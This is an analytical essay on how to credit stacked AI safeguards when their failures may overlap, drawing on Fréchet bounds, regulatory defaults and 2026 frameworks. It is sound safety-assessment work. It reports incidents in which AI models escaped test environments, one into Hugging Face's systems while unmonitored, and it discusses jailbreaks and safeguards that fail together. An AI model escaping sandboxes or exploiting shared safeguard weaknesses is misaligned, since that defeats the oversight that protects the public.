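# Should AI safeguards be assumed to fail together when their dependence is unknown?

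## What it means to credit a stack of safeguards

A company that offers a large language model to the public usually adds several safeguards. An input filter, often a smaller model, blocks requests that look dangerous. An output classifier checks the main model's draft answer and withholds it if, for instance, it contains working instructions for a weapon. On the most sensitive subjects, a human reviewer may look at the exchange before the answer goes out. These measures form a safeguard stack when harm occurs only if all of them fail on the same occasion.

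Developers present a stack of safeguards as safer than any one safeguard in it. How much safer depends on how often the safeguards fail together, which few developers have measured. Without that measurement, anyone who estimates how safe the stack is has to make an assumption. They can cautiously assume that the stack is no better than its best safeguard until someone shows otherwise, or make the far more generous assumption that the safeguards fail independently.

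Managers at an AI company need such a value when they decide whether to release a model, and regulators need it when they check the company's reasoning. People who write safety cases need it too. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) defines safety cases as comprehensive, structured, evidence-based arguments about risk, of a kind that other safety-critical industries already use. OpenAI treats them as something to build towards, and doubts that they can soon be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

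### Single and joint failure

A demand is one occasion on which the safeguards have to work, such as one harmful request. A safeguard fails on a demand if it lets the request or the answer through. Its single failure probability (the marginal probability, in statistics) is the chance that it fails on a demand, whatever the other safeguards do. The joint failure probability is the chance that all the safeguards fail on the same demand. This is the number that matters for a stack, because harm follows only when every safeguard fails.

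In an invented example, a developer tests each safeguard separately on the same large set of harmful requests. The input filter misses 5% of them, the output classifier 10% and the human reviewer 20%. These rates do not determine the probability that all three miss the same request.

If the safeguards fail independently, the chance that all three miss a harmful request is 0.05 × 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.001, or 0.1%. Out of 1,000 harmful requests, 50 get past the filter, five of those get past the classifier, and one of those five gets past the reviewer.

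This calculation depends on the 50 requests that beat the filter being no harder for the classifier than the other 950. They may well be harder, because a request that passes off a question about weapons as routine vaccine research could mislead the filter, the classifier and the reviewer for the same reason. At the extreme, all 50 requests that beat the filter also beat the other two safeguards, and the joint failure probability is 5%. This is worst-case dependence, where the safeguards' failures overlap as much as their individual failure probabilities allow.

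Credit is the reduction in risk that someone making a safety argument may claim for a safeguard or a stack. With the filter alone, one in 20 harmful requests succeeds. If the safeguards are assumed to fail independently, the whole stack gets credit for reducing that to one in 1,000. Under worst-case dependence, the classifier and the reviewer add no credit beyond the filter's. For a service that receives 100,000 harmful requests a year, that means 100 successes under independence and 5,000 under worst-case dependence.

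It also matters how the developer obtained the 10% for the classifier. In normal operation the classifier only sees the answers to requests that the filter has already passed. If the 10% comes from that reduced set, it is a conditional probability, and the dependence between filter and classifier is already in it. Probability theory allows a product of that sort in every case:

P(all fail) = P(filter fails) × P(classifier fails, given that the filter has failed) × P(reviewer fails, given that both have failed)

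If the safeguards fail independently, the two conditional probabilities equal the individual ones, 10% and 20%. Under worst-case dependence, both are 100%. Multiplying the conditional probabilities is valid, but it is a mistake to multiply the individual ones without checking that they still hold for requests that get past the earlier safeguards.

### The limits on joint failure

Although the single failure probabilities do not determine the joint one, they do confine it to a range. The limits bear the name of the French mathematician Maurice Fréchet. For n safeguards with single failure probabilities p₁ to pₙ,

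max(0, p₁ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ P(all fail) ≤ min(p₁, …, pₙ)

The failure rate of the best safeguard is an upper limit on the rate at which all the safeguards fail together, because the best one fails on every demand where they all fail.

The lower limit follows from the chance that at least one safeguard works. That chance cannot exceed the sum of the chances that each works, which is n minus the sum of the p's. The probability of joint failure is one minus that chance, so it is at least 1 − n plus the sum of the p's. In the example this is 0.35 − 2, which is negative, so the lower limit is zero. The limit is above zero only for poor safeguards, such as two that each fail on 60% of demands and so must fail together on at least 20%.

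Suppose the 1,000 harmful requests are ordered from most to least deceptive. The filter fails on requests 1 to 50, the classifier on requests 1 to 100 and the reviewer on requests 1 to 200. These failures nest, so all three safeguards fail on requests 1 to 50. This overlap is the upper limit, because the filter fails on only 50 requests. The pattern arises whenever requests differ only in how deceptive they are and each safeguard works up to a certain level of deception.

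Now suppose that, in the same row, the filter fails on requests 1 to 50, the classifier on 51 to 150 and the reviewer on 151 to 350. Each safeguard fails as often as before, but no request gets past all three. A developer who designs each safeguard to cover the others' gaps is aiming for something like this, and could end up with a stack that fails less often than independence predicts.

The three single rates alone are therefore consistent with any joint failure probability between 0 and 5%. The independent value, 0.1%, is near the bottom of that range. Narrowing the range requires information about how the failures overlap, and checking pairs of safeguards provides only part of it. Suppose a developer finds that every pair in the example fails together exactly as often as independence predicts. The filter and the classifier then fail together on 0.5% of demands, but the reviewer could still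 fail on every one of those. All three would then fail together on 0.5% of demands, five times the independent value.

### Correlation and uncertain failure rates

Worst-case dependence does not require a correlation of 1, though the two are easy to confuse. The correlation between two safeguards compares two lists of scores, one for each safeguard, with a 1 for every demand on which it fails and a 0 for every demand on which it succeeds. The correlation is 1 only if the safeguards fail on exactly the same demands, which is impossible if their failure rates differ. In the nested arrangement, the correlation is below 1 because the classifier fails on requests 51 to 100 and the filter does not.

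If one safeguard has failure probability p and the other a larger one, q, the highest correlation they can have is

√[ p(1 − q) / (q(1 − p)) ]

This gives 0.69 for the filter and the classifier, 0.67 for the classifier and the reviewer, and only 0.46 for the filter and the reviewer. A measured correlation of 0.46 between filter and reviewer would therefore mean that the reviewer failed whenever the filter did, and so stopped nothing the filter had missed, yet a developer might report it as moderate and feel reassured. The conditional failure probability is better to report because it shows directly how much protection is left once the best safeguard has failed.

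The individual failure probabilities are also uncertain. The 5% upper limit on joint failure holds only if the filter really fails on 5% of demands. If that estimate rests on five failures in a test of 100 requests, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.6% to about 11.3%. At the top of that interval, the classifier, with its 10% failure rate, becomes the most reliable safeguard in the stack, and the worst-case joint failure probability doubles from 5% to 10%.

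A failure rate also applies only to a particular population of requests. A filter that misses 5% of last year's test collection may miss a much larger share of this year's requests. Worst-case crediting, the rule that a stack gets only the credit it would earn under worst-case dependence, doesn't protect against this error because it only accounts for overlap between failures. An assessor who wants a cautious overall figure also has to choose cautious failure rates for the individual safeguards.

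### What developers and the EU have published on combining safeguards

In November 2026, OpenAI set out its current practice in *Managing frontier AI risk*, whose main heading is "Defense in depth across the model lifecycle". The document lists model alignment, sandboxing (running a model in an isolated computing environment), blocking safeguards and monitoring. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, the safeguards cover research, employee use and external release, and a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. Outside parties also test the most capable models and their protections against misuse.

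Much of this is not strictly a safeguard stack. A network barrier around a model in training and a filter on public requests guard against different events, so it makes no sense to multiply their failure rates. The research stage does have a real stack, because an escaping model has to get past both the barriers and the monitors. EconoTimes reports that in September 2026 a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access. The barrier failed, but monitors detected the access, and OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

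By contrast, monitoring was not running in an earlier incident, in July 2026, when an unreleased OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model was unmonitored because OpenAI had underestimated what it could do. A monitor that is switched off fails on every demand, however well it did in tests. OpenAI has since made monitoring compulsory for its most capable training runs, which adds roughly 20% to the computing required. EconoTimes also describes a central system that halts the output of the most capable research models if the system itself becomes unavailable, so that an outage does not become a failure on demand.

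OpenAI gives its plainest account of why it combines safeguards in an older document, *How we think about safety and alignment*, an undated statement of principles from the period of its o1 model. OpenAI compares its approach with those used in aerospace, nuclear power and autonomous vehicles, and describes layering defences so that a safety incident requires all of them to fail, which is the definition of a stack. It says that each safeguard has its own strengths and gaps, and that by stacking them "we reduce the odds" that a failure or an attack gets through every layer.

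OpenAI attaches no figure to this. If the comparison is with the best single layer, the sentence is true of any joint failure probability below 5% in the running example, so it rules out only worst-case dependence. OpenAI adds that it tests components individually and end to end. End-to-end tests are more useful here because they count joint failures directly and need no assumption about dependence, but they require many requests when joint failure is rare. To support a claim that joint failure probability is at most 0.1% with 95% confidence, a tester would need about 3,000 representative harmful requests in a row without a joint failure.

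The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* also covers the decision to release a model. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends the level and type of safeguards the model requires, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework.

The other document is OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, which the company wrote to meet its obligations under EU and Californian rules. It commits OpenAI to considering whether its safeguards are sufficient when judging residual risk (the risk that remains with safeguards in place), and to adding appropriate safety margins. If the residual risk is too high, OpenAI does not deploy the model without further mitigation. Section 2.3, on accepting risk, includes a cautious default about capabilities.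 OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a danger threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. Neither that section nor section 2.5, on mitigations, has a similar default about overlap between safeguards, so the treatment of unknown dependence is left to judgement.

The main text in the European Union is the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the code of practice for general-purpose AI. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the code, released on 10 July 2025, as a voluntary tool that helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act. The Commission says the chapter is relevant only to the small number of providers of the most advanced models. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), enforcement of the Act's rules for general-purpose models begins on 2 August 2026.

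Companies that sign the code undertake to do several things that bear on the value of a stack:

- They estimate the probability and severity of harm, in numbers or in words such as "moderate" or "critical" (Measure 3.4).
- They apply a safety margin that allows for uncertainty about their mitigations, including the chance that someone circumvents, deactivates or subverts them (Measure 4.1).
- They put in place safety mitigations robust enough to withstand attacks such as jailbreaking, in which a user words a request so as to get around a model's restrictions (Measure 5.1).
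- They send the Commission's AI Office a detailed justification for accepting the remaining risk, with the foreseeable conditions under which it would cease to hold (Measure 7.2).
- They compare the risk with mitigations in place against the risk from the model when testers have drawn out its full capabilities (Measure 7.3).

The comparison in Measure 7.3 in effect credits all the mitigations together, but Measures 1.1 to 9.4 contain no rule for deriving that credit from the performance of the individual safeguards. A signatory could multiply the safeguards' individual failure probabilities, or take the smallest of them, and present either result in its justification. If it reports the result in words, a reader might not be able to tell which method it used, since "moderate" could describe a joint failure probability of 0.1% or 5%.

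The European Commission chapter comes close to addressing dependence between safeguards in places. One example it gives of a limitation that companies should report under Measure 7.3 is training on undesirable behaviour that makes later instances of the behaviour harder to identify, so that one safeguard weakens another. Measure 5.1 mentions defences against a model's ability to subvert its other mitigations. A recital invokes the precautionary principle where data do not yet permit a complete assessment, but concludes only that companies should take current trends into account when they identify risks. The safety margin in Measure 4.1 seems the natural place to allow for unknown dependence, and the AI Office could probably ask companies to do so there, although the text does not require it.

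An assessor with three single failure probabilities and no data on overlap therefore has to choose a default assumption to use until evidence justifies departing from it. There are four main options. Worst-case crediting gives the stack in the example a joint failure probability of 5%, while assuming independence gives 0.1%. Reliability engineers often use a common-cause factor, such as the beta factor, which assigns a set share of failures to causes that disable the whole group and so normally gives a result between those two. A Bayesian assessor would assign probabilities to the possible degrees of dependence, average the joint failure probability across them, and update the result as results from tests of the whole stack arrive.

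## The precautionary case for assuming the worst

Regulators of toxic chemicals often have to act without knowing an important number, and over several decades they have developed rules for what to assume in the meantime. The case for worst-case crediting applies their approach to a stack of safeguards: the cautious figure applies unless the developer produces evidence for a more favorable one.

### Defaults and the burden of proof

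*Science and Judgment in Risk Assessment*, a 1994 report by a committee of the US National Research Council, reviewed how the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimates the health risks of air pollutants. Its second part, *Strategies for Improving Risk Assessment*, uses a 1983 definition of a default as the option that appears, as a matter of policy, to be the best choice "in the absence of data to the contrary". The EPA can depart from such a default, but whoever wants to use a different assumption bears the burden of proof, and the default needs some statement of the evidence that would meet that burden.

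The committee's main example was cancer risk at low doses. Animal tests use high doses, and nobody can directly observe the risk at the much lower doses people ordinarily encounter. EPA assumed that risk falls in proportion to dose. Anyone who believed that a chemical was harmless below some threshold had to support that belief with adequate evidence about how the chemical causes cancer. EPA chose the linear model without claiming to know it was correct, partly because data and theory substantially supported it and partly because the agency preferred to be cautious when several models were plausible.

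EPA sometimes departed from its defaults. Several chemicals cause kidney tumours in male rats, apparently through a protein that humans do not have in detectable amounts. The agency listed criteria that a chemical had to meet before assessors could disregard such tumours. For the solvent trichloroethylene, EPA's scientific advisers rejected a similar argument about liver tumours in mice because the mechanism was "plausible but unproven". The committee complained that EPA had never written down its general criteria for a departure. Without criteria, officials could drop a default whenever it was politically convenient, but applying criteria too rigidly would turn the default into a fixed rule.

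A developer might argue that an input filter and a human reviewer must miss different requests because they work so differently. By the advisers' standard, that argument is also plausible but unproven until someone tests both safeguards on the same requests.

Assuming independence is also a default, though analysts seldom present it as one. The National Research Council's *Science and Decisions* (2009) uses the term "missing" defaults for assumptions that analysts make without stating them. One of its examples is treating two variables as independent when nobody has information about how they are related. According to the report, this may be reasonable, but it sets the correlation at exactly zero when it could lie anywhere between −1 and 1. A developer who multiplies safeguards' failure rates together has therefore adopted a default without having to defend it.

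The wording of a default also affects who carries the burden of proof. In 2004 and 2005, EPA began to say that it would examine all the relevant data first and turn to a default only if the data were unusable. The 2009 committee worried that EPA would now have to show, for each chemical, that existing science did not justify some other assumption, which could mean working through thousands of references. A rule for AI safeguards could go wrong in the same way if it let regulators use the bound only when the evidence on dependence is inadequate, because they would have to explain what is wrong with each developer's evidence. A rule that required developers to use the bound unless they demonstrated something better would put the work on developers.

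EPA still routinely uses defaults. According to AIHA's *Technical Guidance Summarizes Default Values in EPA Risk Assessments* (2025), the agency applies them to new chemicals when specific information "is not available or substantiated".

### A default about dependence in banking

Banking supervisors once required some banks to assume that severe losses of different types would occur together, unless a bank could justify a different assumption. The Basel II framework, which the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision published in 2004, let these banks use their own models to decide how much capital to hold against operational risk, meaning losses from causes such as fraud, legal errors and computer failures. For each type of loss, a bank estimated an amount that a year's losses would exceed only once in a thousand years. It then had to add these amounts together, as if losses that large would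 all occur in the same year. A bank could use its own estimates of the correlations between losses, and so hold less capital, only if it convinced its national supervisor that its method was sound and allowed for uncertainty in the correlations, particularly in periods of stress.

The difference could be large. Suppose a bank has three types of loss, and each requires €100 million beyond the average loss. Adding these gives €300 million, but if the losses were independent and normally distributed, about €173 million would be enough. When losses are very uneven, the bank's thousand-year loss on the total can even exceed the sum of the thousand-year losses for each type. For a stack of safeguards, by contrast, the chance that all of them fail together cannot exceed the failure rate of the best one.

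The Basel Committee withdrew this approach in reforms it completed in December 2017, whose start date it later moved to January 2023. It had found that banks modelled operational risk so differently that their results were hard to compare. A standard formula based on a bank's income and past losses replaced the banks' own models, so banks no longer have to justify correlations. Because the Committee dropped the models altogether, the change is weak evidence about the addition rule in particular, but it does suggest that a rebuttable default works only if supervisors can judge the rebuttals.

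### The argument and its premises

The precautionary argument for AI safeguards runs as follows:

1. Nobody knows how far the failures of the safeguards overlap.
2. Giving a stack too much credit does more damage than giving it too little.
3. Whoever claims the credit is in the best position to obtain the missing evidence.
4. The claimant should therefore bear the doubt, and the stack should get only the credit that remains under the worst possible overlap.

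Developers are rarely completely ignorant about how safeguards overlap. They usually know whether two safeguards share a base model, and there is some evidence on how much this matters. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) ran 18,000 tasks in which one AI agent handed its work to another, and scored both agents by fixed rules. When the agents ran on the same model, both failed on 90% of the tasks where at least one did. Using a different model for the second agent weakened the association between their failures in all six comparisons. Choosing that model from a different vendor made no significant further difference. Safeguards may behave differently from agents doing tasks, but the result makes near-total overlap in failures a realistic possibility for a filter and a classifier built on the same model.

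Finkel (1994), in *The Case for "Plausible Conservatism" in Choosing and Altering Defaults*, argued that EPA should test whether its assumptions are scientifically plausible and whether they are conservative, giving both standards equal weight. Assuming worst-case dependence is always conservative, but its plausibility depends on what the safeguards have in common. It is less plausible for a filter and a human expert than for safeguards that share more, so Finkel's test supports it better for some stacks than for others. Not knowing the dependence is no more reason to assume maximum overlap than to assume zero, so the choice between them has to rest on the consequences of being wrong.

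Giving safeguards too much credit can do more harm than giving them too little, depending on what the requests are for. Suppose an assessor sees a 10% chance that the failures overlap almost completely and a 90% chance that they are nearly independent, and that the stack is acceptable only if they are nearly independent. Rejecting the stack then has the lower expected harm only if wrongly accepting it does more than nine times as much harm as wrongly rejecting it. That seems likely for help with a biological weapon and unlikely for insults. An assessor who will not assign a probability to the overlap may choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad (a maxmin rule), but would have to justify that rule separately.

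Refusing to approve a model can also cause harm. *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) rejects strong versions of the principle, which place the burden of proof on anyone who creates a potential risk. Sunstein argues that these versions give no guidance because every option, including doing nothing, creates some risk and is therefore forbidden. A regulator who holds back a model that finds software flaws, for example, leaves those flaws open for longer. Worst-case crediting is narrower than the principle Sunstein rejected because it sets how much credit a stack of safeguards gets and leaves others to decide how much risk is acceptable. But if the acceptable risk is below the failure rate of the best safeguard, the rule keeps the model off the market until the developer produces evidence.

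Another asymmetry is how easily people notice an error. Bhardwaj and colleagues' method for certifying chains of agents defaults to a looser calculation that is valid whether or not the chain ran end to end on the same tasks, and it uses a tighter one only if the user states that it did. A user who forgets to state this gets a weaker certificate than the data would support, but one who states it wrongly gets an unsound certificate, and nobody can detect the mistake by inspecting the results. Developers who multiply failure rates without grounds have the same problem, because the result looks the same as it would if the multiplication were justified.

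The developer is usually well placed to collect evidence on overlap, because it controls the safeguards and can run all of them on the same requests. In the example, it could run the classifier on the 50 requests that beat the filter. If the classifier missed ten, its failure rate on those requests would be 20%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 10% to 34%. Taking the filter's 5% failure rate as given, the two safeguards would fail together on at most about 1.7% of demands, a third of the worst-case figure. This result would justify a large departure from the default, at least for requests like those tested.

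A small company, however, may buy its model from one supplier and its filter from another and be unable to find out whether the two share a base model or training data. Its suppliers are then the best source of evidence, so the burden would have to pass to them. Developers also have an interest in the result, which is a reason to have someone else run or check the tests, even if the developer pays for them.

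Test results can also be weaker evidence than they look. A developer might fit a standard statistical model of dependence to them and report the joint failure probability that the model implies. Bhardwaj and colleagues proved that a confidence limit obtained this way can become less trustworthy as data accumulate. They constructed two cases in which three components had the same individual and pairwise rates, but all three succeeded together 39% of the time in one case and 33% in the other. A model fitted to those rates gives 39% for both, so in the second case more data only narrows the interval around the wrong value.

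EPA cut its estimate of methylene chloride's cancer risk about ninefold after research on how mice and humans break the chemical down. At least one later analysis, which the National Academies committee cited, suggested that the uncertainty in the new model should have led a cautious agency to raise the estimate instead.

Even if all three premises hold, they don't settle how severe the default should be. A regulator could put the burden on developers with a milder assumption, such as a fixed common-cause factor. The main advantage of the worst case is that the individual failure rates determine it completely, so nobody can adjust it to suit a particular release. The National Research Council's *Scientific Review of the Proposed Risk Assessment Bulletin* (2007) called standardised defaults critical for preventing people from manipulating individual assessments to reach a predetermined outcome.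 *Default and Inference Options*, a paper on the website of the research institute Resources for the Future, similarly argues that when senior officials delegate decisions, defaults limit staff discretion and must be "hard", meaning that departing from them requires a high standard of evidence. A fixed common-cause factor would share some of this advantage, provided that the regulator, not the developer, chose its value.

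### Two proposals for AI systems

Two frameworks from 2026 apply these bounds to AI. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) describes a procedure for deciding whether an organisation may deploy an AI system. It comes close to stating worst-case crediting as a formal default. When the dependence between two controls is unknown, the assessor uses the Fréchet bounds unless someone has demonstrated independence.

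Srivastava also says what would count as a demonstration. The controls should have separate code, data, vendors and causes of failure. For controls that guard against serious harm, the assessor treats a claim of independence as doubtful unless a test with both controls degraded supports it. Other rules limit the credit for each control on its own:

- A control earns no credit without evidence that it works.
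- For serious or irreversible harms, the evidence cannot come only from the team that built or operates the system.
- The assessor records the remaining risk as an upper limit, or states openly that no estimate is possible, and never enters it as zero by omission.

Srivastava illustrates the procedure with an invented customer-service agent that can issue refunds. A server-side check blocks refunds above a limit, and a human approval step remains in place. In 60 forced attempts, no excessive refund gets through, which gives an upper bound of 6% on the failure rate. Srivastava records 6% as the remaining risk and does not reduce it further for the human approval. Worst-case crediting would give the same result, although the example does not directly apply the rule for dependent controls.

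The standard of proof needs more work. Srivastava lists separate vendors as evidence for independence, but in the experiment by Bhardwaj and colleagues, changing the vendor made no significant difference once the models differed. The dependence rule also allows only the bound or the product, even when a developer can show that failures overlap by about a third. Such a developer would do better to test the controls together and use the measured joint rate. R-BED is a specification, and Srivastava states that nobody has yet validated any part of it empirically.

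*SAGE* (Eslamimehr, 2026) proposes an architecture for controlling high-risk generative AI and gives a separate limit for each state of knowledge about its detectors. In the common-cause case, an event with probability at most γ, such as a fault in a shared base model, may defeat every detector at once. Without that event, the detectors fail independently.

| What the developer can show | Upper limit on joint failure | Running example |
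|---|---|---|
| Individual failure rates only | min(p₁, …, pₙ) | 5% |
| Independence | p₁ × … × pₙ | 0.1% |
| Independence except during a common cause of probability γ | γ + (1 − γ) × p₁ × … × pₙ | 1.1% if γ is 1% |

In the common-cause row, the p's are the failure rates when the common cause is absent. The limit follows from assuming that every safeguard fails whenever the common cause occurs.

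A developer who knows only the individual failure rates has to use the lowest of them as the limit on how often all the safeguards fail together, because any tighter limit requires evidence about dependence. Eslamimehr calls independence "an engineering aspiration, not a default fact", because layers that share training data, base models, policy categories or infrastructure fail together. To get a tighter limit, the developer has to estimate γ and the correlations between detectors, using attacks by testers and exercises that simulate changing conditions, and record the estimates in a signed document that accompanies the release.

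If a regulator requires a joint failure probability of at most 0.5% and γ is 1%, the common-cause limit means that the developer cannot show compliance by improving individual detectors and has to reduce γ. If γ is 0.3%, the product of the individual failure rates can be as high as 0.2%, and the three safeguards in the example meet this requirement.

### Objections to building caution into the estimate

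Cautious estimates can misdirect money and attention. Nichols and Zeckhauser (1986) wrote in *The Perils of Prudence* that if one set of assumptions implies one cancer case per 100,000 people and another implies one per 10,000, most agencies would use the second even if it were much less likely to be accurate. For formaldehyde, the cautious default of extrapolating linearly from the highest dose predicted 37 nasal tumours in rats at 5.6 parts per million, but researchers observed two.

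Worst-case crediting can distort priorities among AI risks in the same way. Suppose a developer protects against requests for help with cyberattacks by a single filter that misses 4%, and against requests about weapons by the three safeguards of the running example. Under worst-case crediting, the weapons safeguards look weaker because they are assumed to miss 5%. If they actually fail together on only 0.5% of demands, the developer will spend its next budget on them when the cyberattack filter needs it more. An assessor who takes the top of the confidence interval for each failure rate and then assumes the worst overlap has also been cautious twice, and readers of the final figure may not realise it.

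The objection is strong against using the worst case to rank risks, but weaker against using it to decide whether a developer has shown that its stack reduces risk as much as claimed. The two tasks can use different figures. The National Academies committee recommended telling decision-makers about plausible alternatives to a default assumption, and how these would change the estimate, even when the default is kept. It also favoured cheap, cautious screening first, with fuller analysis if the screening could not rule out a problem. Under this approach, a developer whose best safeguard meets the target alone could skip measuring how much its safeguards' failures overlap, while one whose stack fails the worst-case test would have a reason to measure it.

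Other critics accept caution but want it kept out of the estimate. According to an article published by the Cato Institute, the US government's 1990 Regulatory Program complained that the size of a safety margin is a value judgment for the officials who manage risk, and that analysts should not hide it in a supposedly scientific assessment. Terje Aven, a Norwegian risk researcher, reached a similar conclusion in *On the Use of Conservatism in Risk Assessments* (2016). He recommended that analysts give their best judgment, show how sensitive it is to their assumptions, and state how strong the supporting knowledge is.

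The 1994 committee split over a related question and recommended no principle for choosing defaults. Roger McClellan and Warner North, who opposed Finkel's appendix with their own in the same National Academies report, accepted that EPA's existing defaults were both plausible and protective. They doubted that the same standard should govern departures from them, and wanted assessments to reflect current scientific understanding.

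Aven is right about one way of using the bound. An assessor who reports that the stack in the example fails on 5% of demands has presented a cautious assumption as a finding. The assessor can avoid this by reporting that the joint failure probability lies between 0% and 5%, which follows from the individual rates alone. A published rule can then require that a stack with no evidence on overlap be assessed at the upper end of the range. This puts the caution in the rule, where people can see it and argue about it. A best judgment would still be useful beside the range, but when nobody has measured the overlap, it has little evidence behind it and often comes from the developer.

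The last complaint is that bounds without assumptions are too weak to use. Discussing the probability that every component in a chain succeeds, Bhardwaj and colleagues write that dropping independence leaves "a number that is right and useless". The guaranteed minimum for this probability is the lower Fréchet limit again, with success rates in place of failure rates. For m components, it is zero whenever the average success rate is 1 − 1/m or less. Four components that each succeed 75% of the time might therefore never all succeed on the same task. The researchers propose measuring how often components succeed together. In their data on four-stage chains, adding results for groups of three stages to those for single stages and pairs raised the guaranteed minimum from about 25% to 41%.

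Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, raise a similar worry about an agent with three layers of assurance. Each layer guarantees a different property, such as compliance with policy or safe physical movement, so a failure in any layer makes the system unsafe. They describe the resulting bounds as valid but possibly too conservative to certify a system that meets its target.

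A stack of safeguards prevents harm if at least one of them works, so it can never fail more often than its best safeguard. If four safeguards each stop 75% of harmful requests, the stack fails on at most 25%. Some protection is guaranteed as long as at least one safeguard stops some harmful requests on its own.

The two bounds also differ in how far they are from the figures under independence. If three components succeed 95%, 90% and 80% of the time and all three have to succeed, the system succeeds at least 65% of the time, compared with 68.4% under independence, so the assumption makes little difference. If one success is enough, the worst-case failure rate is the running example's 5%, which is fifty times the 0.1% under independence.

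The bound for a stack is also weak because it can never show that the stack is better than its best safeguard. A regulator who requires a joint failure probability of at most 0.1% would reject the stack in the example no matter how many similar safeguards the developer added. To pass, one safeguard would have to reach 0.1% alone, or the developer would have to measure how the safeguards fail together.

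## The case for assuming independence

If safeguards are assumed to fail together, a developer gets no credit for a second or third safeguard until someone measures how the failures overlap. Assuming independence lets the developer multiply the failure rates and get credit for every safeguard immediately. Developers often justify combining safeguards this way, and *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) describes it as the usual argument for placing several checks between an AI agent and the actions it proposes.

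### Simplicity and maximum entropy

For a single stack of safeguards, simplicity does not favour multiplying the failure rates over taking the smallest one. Both methods need only the individual rates and produce one number, and taking the smallest requires less arithmetic. Simplicity is a stronger reason to assume independence in a large fault tree, a diagram engineers use to break down a system's failure into combinations of component failures. Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues (2004), in *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis*, note that finding the tightest bounds without assuming independence can take an impractical amount of computing. Slightly looser bounds are still quick to calculate.

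A stronger argument comes from information theory. Entropy measures how evenly a probability distribution spreads over the possible outcomes. In 1957 the physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed that someone who knows only a few facts about a distribution should choose the highest-entropy distribution that fits them, because any other choice assumes information they don't have. If the only known facts are each safeguard's probability of failure, that distribution is the one in which the safeguards fail independently. The combined entropy of two safeguards' results is the sum of their separate entropies, minus the information one result gives about the other. The individual failure probabilities fix the sum, and the amount subtracted is zero only if the safeguards are independent.

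Multiplying the safeguards' individual probabilities also gives the lowest worst-case average penalty under a logarithmic scoring rule. Suppose a forecaster gives a probability for each combination of success and failure, and is penalized by minus the logarithm of the probability given to the combination that occurs. The logarithm of a product is a sum with one term for each safeguard, so a forecaster who multiplies has the same average penalty however the failures overlap. Any other forecast has a higher average penalty than this if the safeguards turn out to be independent, so its worst case is higher too.

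However, the harm from an unsafe release does not follow that penalty. If the filter that misses 5% of harmful requests and the classifier that misses 10% fail independently, both miss the same 0.5% of requests and the entropy is 0.755 bits. If both miss the same 1%, twice as many harmful requests succeed, but the entropy falls only to 0.752 bits. If they never fail together, it is 0.748 bits. Entropy depends on all four combinations of success and failure, and joint failure, the one that matters for safety, is so rare that it hardly affects the total.

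### Unknown dependence and known independence

Ferson and colleagues, writing for Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, made the more basic reply that not knowing how two events depend on each other is different from knowing that they are independent. A lack of evidence about dependence, they wrote, "does not by itself justify an assumption of independence". An assessor who multiplies the two probabilities is making a specific claim about how often both events occur, with no more evidence for it than for many other claims.

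Their main example is a pump that fills a tank with compressed air. The tank ruptures if it is defective, if the relay that controls the pump motor fails, or if the pressure switch and any one of three backup components both fail. The usual calculation, which assumes independence, gives a rupture probability of about 3.5 in 100,000 per demand. Without any assumption about dependence, the probability lies between 3 and 14 in 100,000.

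Nearly all of the increase comes from the pressure switch and its backup, the only part of the system that fails only if two components both fail. The chance of both failing is about 1.6 in 100 million if the failures are independent, but it could be as high as one in 10,000, about 6,000 times greater, if they are not. A stack of AI safeguards is like the switch and its backup, because it fails only if every safeguard in it fails.

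Ferson and colleagues concluded that "the default should be no assumption rather than an independence assumption". They would start from the full range of possible values and narrow it as evidence arrives. They report the whole range and leave others to choose a value within it, so their approach is not quite worst-case crediting. They also accept multiplication where reliable evidence or a compelling argument supports it.

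Partial knowledge can also narrow the range. If an assessor can show that the filter and the classifier fail together at least as often as independence predicts, their joint failure probability lies between 0.5% and 5%. The product, 0.5%, is then the most optimistic value in the range.

### Why separate development is not enough

One argument for independence is that the safeguards came from different teams that never spoke to each other. In 1985 David Eckhardt of NASA and his co-author Larry Lee published a model that shows why this is not enough. They had software in mind, but the reasoning applies equally to safeguards:

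1. Imagine all the safeguards that competent teams might have produced from the same instructions. Developing one safeguard amounts to drawing one at random from this population.
2. For each type of demand x, let θ(x) be the share of those safeguards that fail on it. This is a measure of how difficult the demand is.
3. The failure probability of a randomly developed safeguard is the average difficulty over all demands, p = E[θ].
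4. Two teams that work separately make two separate draws. On a demand of type x, both safeguards therefore fail with probability θ(x) × θ(x), or θ(x)².
5. The joint failure probability is the average of θ² over all demands, E[θ²] = p² + Var(θ).

The variance, Var(θ), measures how unevenly difficulty is spread across demands. Multiplying the safeguards' failure probabilities gives the correct probability that they fail together only if this variance is zero, meaning every type of demand is equally difficult. Otherwise, the probability of failing together is higher than this product, even though neither team influenced the other.

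Suppose that 90% of demands are easy and 10% are hard:

| | Easy demands | Hard demands | All demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of demands | 90% | 10% | 100% |
| One safeguard fails (θ) | 1% | 41% | 5% |
| Both safeguards fail (θ²) | 0.01% | 16.81% | 1.69% |

Each safeguard fails on 5% of demands, so independence predicts that both fail on 0.25%. The true figure is 1.69%, almost seven times higher but still well below the worst case of 5%. It is higher because a demand that gets past one safeguard is probably a hard one. Hard demands make up only 10% of the total but 82% of those that get past the first safeguard, so the second safeguard fails on about 34% of the demands that reach it.

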